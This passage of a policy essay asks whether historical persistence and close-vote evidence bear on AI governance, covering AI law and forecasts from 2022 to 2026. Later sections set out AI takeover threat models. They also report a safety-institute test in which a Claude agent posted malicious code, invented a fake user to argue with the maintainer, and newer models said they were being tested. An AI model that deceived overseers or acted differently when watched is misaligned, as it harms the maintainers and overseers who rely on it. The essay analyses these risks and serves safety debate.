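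If these findings are right, some past choices had enormous influence, and Garfinkel is too doubtful about lasting effects. The findings would also mean that later generations had many decades to undo the damage and didn't manage to.

The economist Morgan Kelly thinks much of this evidence may be an illusion, because neighbouring places resemble each other. Suppose a researcher compares the number of medieval monasteries in each Italian town with the number of bicycles there today. If both happen to rise from south to north, they will appear closely connected even though neither affects the other. Because nearby towns are so similar, 250 towns may contain little more information than a dozen independent ones. VoxEU's *The standard errors of persistence* describes how Kelly noticed this pattern in many of the studies.

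Conley and Kelly (2024) show how serious the problem can be in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. They placed 250 imaginary towns on a map and gave each one two unrelated numbers that varied smoothly from place to place. An ordinary statistical test should find a significant connection about 5% of the time, but it found one in 38% of their simulations, and 8% of the results looked strong enough that most researchers would consider them beyond doubt.

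They then re-examined a leading result from each of 30 studies in major journals. Allowing for broad regional differences alone made 11 of the 30 results statistically insignificant. After a fuller correction, only two were significant at the usual 5% level and another two at 10%. In two-thirds of the studies, the effect was reversed in at least one region.

Conley and Kelly leave open the possibility that the past has lasting effects. With so few independent observations, a real effect could easily fail to reach significance, and they warn against using their results to judge any single study. The same worry partly applies to Figueroa and Fouka's comparison of English parishes, because coal and water power also cluster geographically. The persistence studies are therefore weak evidence either way until somebody finds cases in which chance, rather than geography, decided which places were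 affected.

### Narrow wins and narrow defeats

Close votes come nearer to providing such cases. If one proposal gets 50.5% of the vote and another gets 49.5%, something as random as rain on polling day may explain the difference. Researchers can therefore treat the result almost as a coin toss and compare proposals that barely passed with those that barely failed. They call this a regression discontinuity design because they look for a jump in later outcomes at the vote share needed to pass.

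The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on since 1900 in referendums decided by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Passing a referendum made the policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly won a vote were law, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly lost, so a narrow defeat roughly halved a policy's chance of being law a century later. Of every 100 policies that narrowly lost, roughly 40 were law by then anyway, 20 would not have lasted even if they had won, and 40 would have been law if a few more people had voted for them. Most of the losing policies that later became law did so within the first few years or decades.

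The pattern was similar across policy areas and for policies of the left and right. It was no weaker for policies with large effects on state budgets, so trivial laws that nobody bothers to repeal don't fully explain it. Smaller samples from the US Congress and other countries showed much the same pattern, although bills defeated in Congress often passed later in a weaker form.

The evidence on land conservation is more hopeful, at least over a few years. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) examines 1,640 referendums on paying to preserve open land, held in 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012. Places where a proposal had narrowly failed held about 0.47 more referendums in the next five years than places where one had narrowly passed, and approved about 0.28 more. Gill and colleagues take this to mean that nearly half of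 the places that lost tried again and more than a quarter succeeded. They also cite research by Stephanie Cellini and others, who found that school districts often won approval for borrowing after an initial defeat.

Still, places where the vote failed at first never obtained as much money for conservation, on average, as places where it passed. Buying a particular farm also differs from passing a law, because a developer may have built on the land by the time voters agree to buy it.

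The two studies together allow a rough test of whether chances are independent. If 28% of defeated proposals succeed within five years, and the chance is the same every year, it must be about 6.4% a year:

1 − 0.936⁵ ≈ 28%.

At that rate, more than 99% would succeed at least once within a century. Yet fewer than 40% of the narrowly defeated state policies were in force by then. Repeal cannot explain the difference, because nearly 80% of the narrow winners were still in force. The comparison is rough because it mixes state policies with local land purchases, but the gap is very large. Either some defeated proposals have good prospects and soon succeed while others never had much chance, or the chance of success shrinks with time. In both cases, counting the years in which people could have tried again greatly exaggerates how many chances they had.

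In Britain, the ten-hours bill failed by ten votes in 1846 and passed the following year, while Wilberforce waited eleven years for the abolition of the slave trade after losing by four votes. The American figures suggest that many narrow defeats are never reversed. Few people write books about those, and a historian who remembers only the two British cases would think that narrow defeats are usually reversed eventually.

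Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people stop paying attention. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then falls back to normal whether the policy passed or failed. There is little sign that living with a policy makes voters like it. Many laws may therefore be in force, or not, for reasons unrelated to what voters want now.

This differs from the lock-in that Collingridge and Arthur described. Reversing a referendum defeat doesn't require rebuilding suburbs, and supporters could often put the question again if enough of them still cared. Repeated attempts do improve a defeated policy's chances. Freitas-Groff estimates that winning raises a policy's later chances by just over 40 percentage points, and that the figure would be about 60 if nobody tried again after a defeat.

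The close-vote studies are limited as evidence about transformative change. They cover proposals popular enough to win about half the vote, in a country whose basic institutions survived the whole century. In a simulation, Freitas-Groff found that the effect after 100 years was about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55% support, because popular proposals are more likely to pass eventually. A policy can also remain law but stop having its intended effect, as Spain's laws in America did almost from the start. And a referendum is an unusually convenient chance to act, with a known date and a clear question. People trying to redirect an industry or prevent a war seldom have either, so their missed chances may well return less often.

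Capoccia's study of Germany and the California group's study of the internet fit the view that early losses can be hard to reverse, though neither study shows how often this happens. The votes also show that early wins tend to last, which helps whichever side wins first.

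## The AI transition since 2022, and whether the precedents apply to it

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have tried to steer AI through company promises, American state laws, a European regulation and a White House agreement. Most of these attempts are too recent to judge by their results, but it is already clear which opportunities people used and how much of each proposal survived.

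### Promises from companies

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their models for dangers before release, partly with outside experts. That October, President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their test results to the government. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set and publish their own limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. Of these measures, only Biden's order had legal force, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

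The Trump administration later obtained voluntary commitments of its own, in an accord that leading developers signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that they agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and supervision by their boards, and that the administration was considering whether to make the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

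On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls, so they may hire auditors a month before those standards exist. They have promised to meet both deadlines but are not legally required to.

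### California's second attempt

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test powerful models before release and held them liable for "critical harms" such as major cyberattacks. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He called the bill "well-intentioned" but complained that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the model was used where mistakes would be dangerous. He also warned, in a message quoted by The Hill, that concentrating on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

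Newsom then asked for the expert report that warned about closing policy windows. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a different bill, SB 53. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) lists its main terms. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they apply recognised safety standards. Companies and members of the public can report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, the law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties. The law's starting date is 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

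The American votes on land conservation showed that reformers rarely recover from a defeat so quickly. But like many bills that Congress first defeated and later passed, California's was weaker when it passed. SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for the critical harms that SB 1047 was about. Several large developers had also already promised in Seoul to publish frameworks, so the law's useful but modest effect was mostly to make that promise enforceable.

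SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend updates every year. This is somewhat like the Montreal Protocol's review procedure, but to adopt any recommendation, California's legislature would still have to pass another bill and get the governor to sign it.

### Europe's moving deadlines

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and based it on the risks of particular uses. National governments and the European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A slow legislature can therefore adapt to a surprise, at least if it comes before the final vote. The Act became law in 2024, already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

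Part of that timetable has slipped. In June 2026 the Parliament approved changes intended to help companies comply, along with a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The rules for standalone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028, but the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI began on schedule (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).

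Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act regulates too much and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", a way for Brussels to buy itself time. People who want strict rules can also object to the delay, because an employer who adopts a screening system during those sixteen months will organise its hiring around it, making the system harder for regulators to change.

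### Bills in Congress

By mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House of Representatives, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators' ideas included an AI "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence, but there was no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

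By early December there were three more substantial proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one with support from both parties, though so far just one Republican backs it.

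Some campaigners fear a weak law more than no law. In October somebody leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could prevent stronger regulation later. In the past, weak measures have both helped and hindered stronger reform. The ineffective Factory Act of 1802 helped later reformers, but the planters' promises of 1797 helped to block Wilberforce.

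The first two of the four questions are easy to answer for these attempts as a group, because there were openings and people used several of them. The third is much harder. Developers now publish more about how they test their models, but it is difficult to name a harm that any of these measures prevented. Some answers to the fourth are already discouraging, since Biden's order has been revoked and Europe postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems before they took effect.

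### Whether this transition is slow

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually over years even if capabilities jump, and for a while capabilities also seemed to be advancing more slowly than forecast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within one year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Even at 65%, a year of the scenario would take only about eighteen months.

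In November 2026 the same group changed its mind about the timing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. (If speed-ups compound, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be between about 1.2 and 2.4 times.

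The forecasters now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

They used several methods, which gave dates for the AI researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on figures that Anthropic published about itself. Less than three months earlier, even in the group's most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4%. A surprise that big means that either the old model or the new estimate is badly wrong. The group thinks it was the old model, but hasn't yet worked out why.

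That same month Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings and had just joined OpenAI's board, gave three lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary citizen is to stop the American military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He put it at about 10% for the next year alone, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

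Christiano's numbers are judgements, and other experts' are much lower. But he was once the best-known advocate of a slow takeoff. In 2018 he argued that the world economy would probably double in four years before it ever doubled in one. That would be slower than an overnight explosion but still far faster than anything in economic history. Someone can expect a slow takeoff in this sense and still expect most legislatures to respond too late.

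The two views of speed are also partly about different places. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and worry about lawsuits, which are the delays Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. An AI company that uses its own models for research faces far fewer delays. So AI could spread slowly through the economy while improving rapidly inside a few companies, and people watching hospitals and offices would see little reason to hurry.

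### How long laws take

The table compares some earlier reforms with two laws on AI. The third date is when the main rules took full effect or, for the cotton mills, when Parliament appointed the first inspectors.

| Case | First warning or proposal | Law or treaty | In full effect or enforced | Years in total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ending the British slave trade | 1791 | 1807 | 1808 | 17 |
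| Limiting children's hours in cotton mills | 1802 | 1802 | 1833 | 31 |
| Ending CFC production in richer countries | 1974 | 1987 | 1996 | 22 |
| Banning leaded petrol in the United States | 1925 | 1970s | 1996 | 71 |
| EU AI Act | 2021 | 2024 | 2028 (planned) | 7 |
| California's law on advanced AI | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2 |

By these standards, lawmakers have acted quickly on AI. The comparison makes them look a little better than they should, because California mainly asked companies to publish documents, which is much easier than asking merchants to give up a trade.

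But they have been slow by the standards of the November forecast. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start eighteen months after it became law, so if Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would start in July 2028. For them to start by the end of 2027, Congress would have had to pass the Act by the end of June 2026, about five months before its sponsors published the draft.

Governments can act faster when they want to. Biden signed his order eleven months after ChatGPT's release, and the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt a dangerous model almost immediately. But an emergency power is useful only if officials recognise the emergency, and people may disobey even a law that is passed quickly. King Ferdinand issued the Laws of Burgos a year after Montesinos's sermon, and the colonists mostly ignored them.

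Lifland and colleagues think people can still influence the outcome, and they published their forecast partly to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Otherwise, according to Patel's (2026) summary of the argument in *Paul Christiano*, China could steal a superintelligence while companies were still developing it, and the companies could then no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. If Christiano is right, poor security now could remove a later chance to pause.

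### Whether there is a decisive attempt

The historical precedents are most useful if people can still correct AI after something has gone badly wrong. Carlsmith has tried to identify when that would no longer be possible. He asks whether any AI system, or set of systems, will ever be able to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. Once that is possible, people would depend on those systems not trying to. The moment it first becomes possible is called the "first critical try", and people might not notice when it arrives.

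Carlsmith distinguishes four forms of this power:

- **Unilateral:** one system could take over without help from any other AI.
- **Coordinated:** several systems could take over by working together, and are able to do so.
- **Short-term correlated:** many systems could disempower people by seeking power separately within a short time.
- **Long-term correlated:** the same could happen even if the separate attempts were spread over a long time.

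He thinks people have a reasonable chance of preventing the first by making sure that no single system is stronger than everybody else combined. But the best defence against a powerful AI may be other powerful AIs, which might then be able to take over together. People could try to stop them from communicating in secret, but that would not prevent the third kind, because a war or one system's rebellion could prompt many systems to seize power at the same time. The fourth is easier to prevent, since people would have more time to notice and stop each attempt.

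An invented example shows how much the risk of losing control of AI depends on how quickly people can fix rogue systems. Suppose there are ten AI systems, each with a 1% chance of going rogue in any week, and people lose control if three are rogue at the same time. If people can fix a rogue system within the week, the chance of three going rogue in the same week is about 1 in 9,000, which adds up to roughly 0.6% over a year. If fixing one takes a whole year, the chance of at least three going rogue in that year is about 84%. These calculations assume that the systems go rogue independently. If a war made them all go rogue on the same day, fixing each one within a week might not be fast enough.

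Carlsmith adds that a critical try is not necessarily likely to fail. Astronauts landed on the moon on the first attempt because engineers had learned enough from less dangerous missions. People could also get through one critical try and then face another with a stronger system, much as they survived one nuclear crisis and then faced another.

### What weak systems can teach about strong ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that people can practise for AI as they did for going to the moon. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, written to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say their argument doesn't depend on whether progress is fast or slow. Researchers can learn a great deal about weak AIs, but any AI weak enough to study safely will differ in many important ways from the first one strong enough to take over. They think even a mature science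 would struggle to allow for all those differences in advance, and the science of AI isn't mature, because developers grow their systems through training and don't understand in detail what results.

They also reject the idea that mostly good behaviour would produce a mostly good outcome. An AI that behaves well 95% of the time while people can correct it might still do something terrible once they can't.

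Lessons have sometimes failed to carry over to new situations, as with Ricardo's early confidence about displaced workers and the Los Alamos calculation for the hydrogen bomb. But people survived these mistakes, so the examples don't show how often such failures happen.

Several researchers have replied that people are already learning a lot from smaller failures. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks the problem is easier than he expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He doubts that any new model will suddenly be able to take over, since models are expensive to build, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far improved smoothly from one to the next. Researchers also create small models that deceive or cheat to see which remedies work.

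The main limit of this reply comes from the same article, in which Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models are not yet really superhuman. Garriga-Alonso's point about smooth progress also looks less secure since METR estimated that progress had suddenly accelerated, though faster progress can still be smooth.

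A test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 supports both sides. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a software project and, when the human maintainer got in its way, invented another user to argue that the code was reasonable. The institute reported no resulting harm, so people could study the failure and try to correct it. When the institute repeated the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested. The lower rate of attacks therefore doesn't show whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting tests.

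Few of the historical harms raised this difficulty. Lead, for example, did not behave differently when Patterson measured it. Mill owners were an exception because they changed their behavior when inspectors came, and a capable AI may do the same when people test it.

### Losing the power to intervene

People could also lose the ability to steer AI without any takeover attempt. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, an essay on an AI forum, accepts nearly all of the optimists' assumptions, including that AI improves smoothly, that early systems are fairly kind, that experiments on them are informative and that defences stop the first dangerous outbreaks. It still predicts that most biological humans will die out within roughly 10 to 80 years unless somebody establishes very robust safeguards early.

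The reasoning is evolutionary. Digital minds can copy and change themselves, and some will want to take as many resources as they can. These will leave more copies than the others. While unclaimed matter is plentiful in the solar system, the others can leave people alone and still have enough. Once it runs out, they will be competing with rivals that don't leave people alone. The essay presents the argument as very uncertain, and it fails if one authority, or a firm agreement among the AIs, can prevent this competition.

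A less exotic version of this argument doesn't depend on evolution. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. This need gave ordinary people much of their influence in earlier transformations. They could threaten to strike, as Sharpe did in Jamaica and French socialists considered doing before 1914. If AI did the work and the fighting, a strike would put no pressure on governments or companies.

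The best reply is that people can keep power without being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote and own property, and politicians in most democracies are afraid to offend them. If people notice their usefulness declining, they can use their remaining influence to secure legal control over AI, and use early, cooperative AIs to help enforce it. The essay on smooth takeoff accepts that such an early agreement would solve the problem. But pensioners' rights depend on judges, police officers and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves. AI systems in those jobs would have no such reason to respect human rights, so people would have to rely on having trained them well.

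A reader who commented on the essay still preferred to muddle through. The reader's reason, close to Garfinkel's, was that nobody who saw the first steam engines in 1712 could have foreseen all their consequences, and a grand plan made then might have done more harm than good. That is a fair description of 1712, but muddling through worked, as far as it did, because people could still pass laws about mills in 1833 and sewers in 1875 and make the owners obey. Anyone who recommends it for AI has to explain why people would still have that power later.
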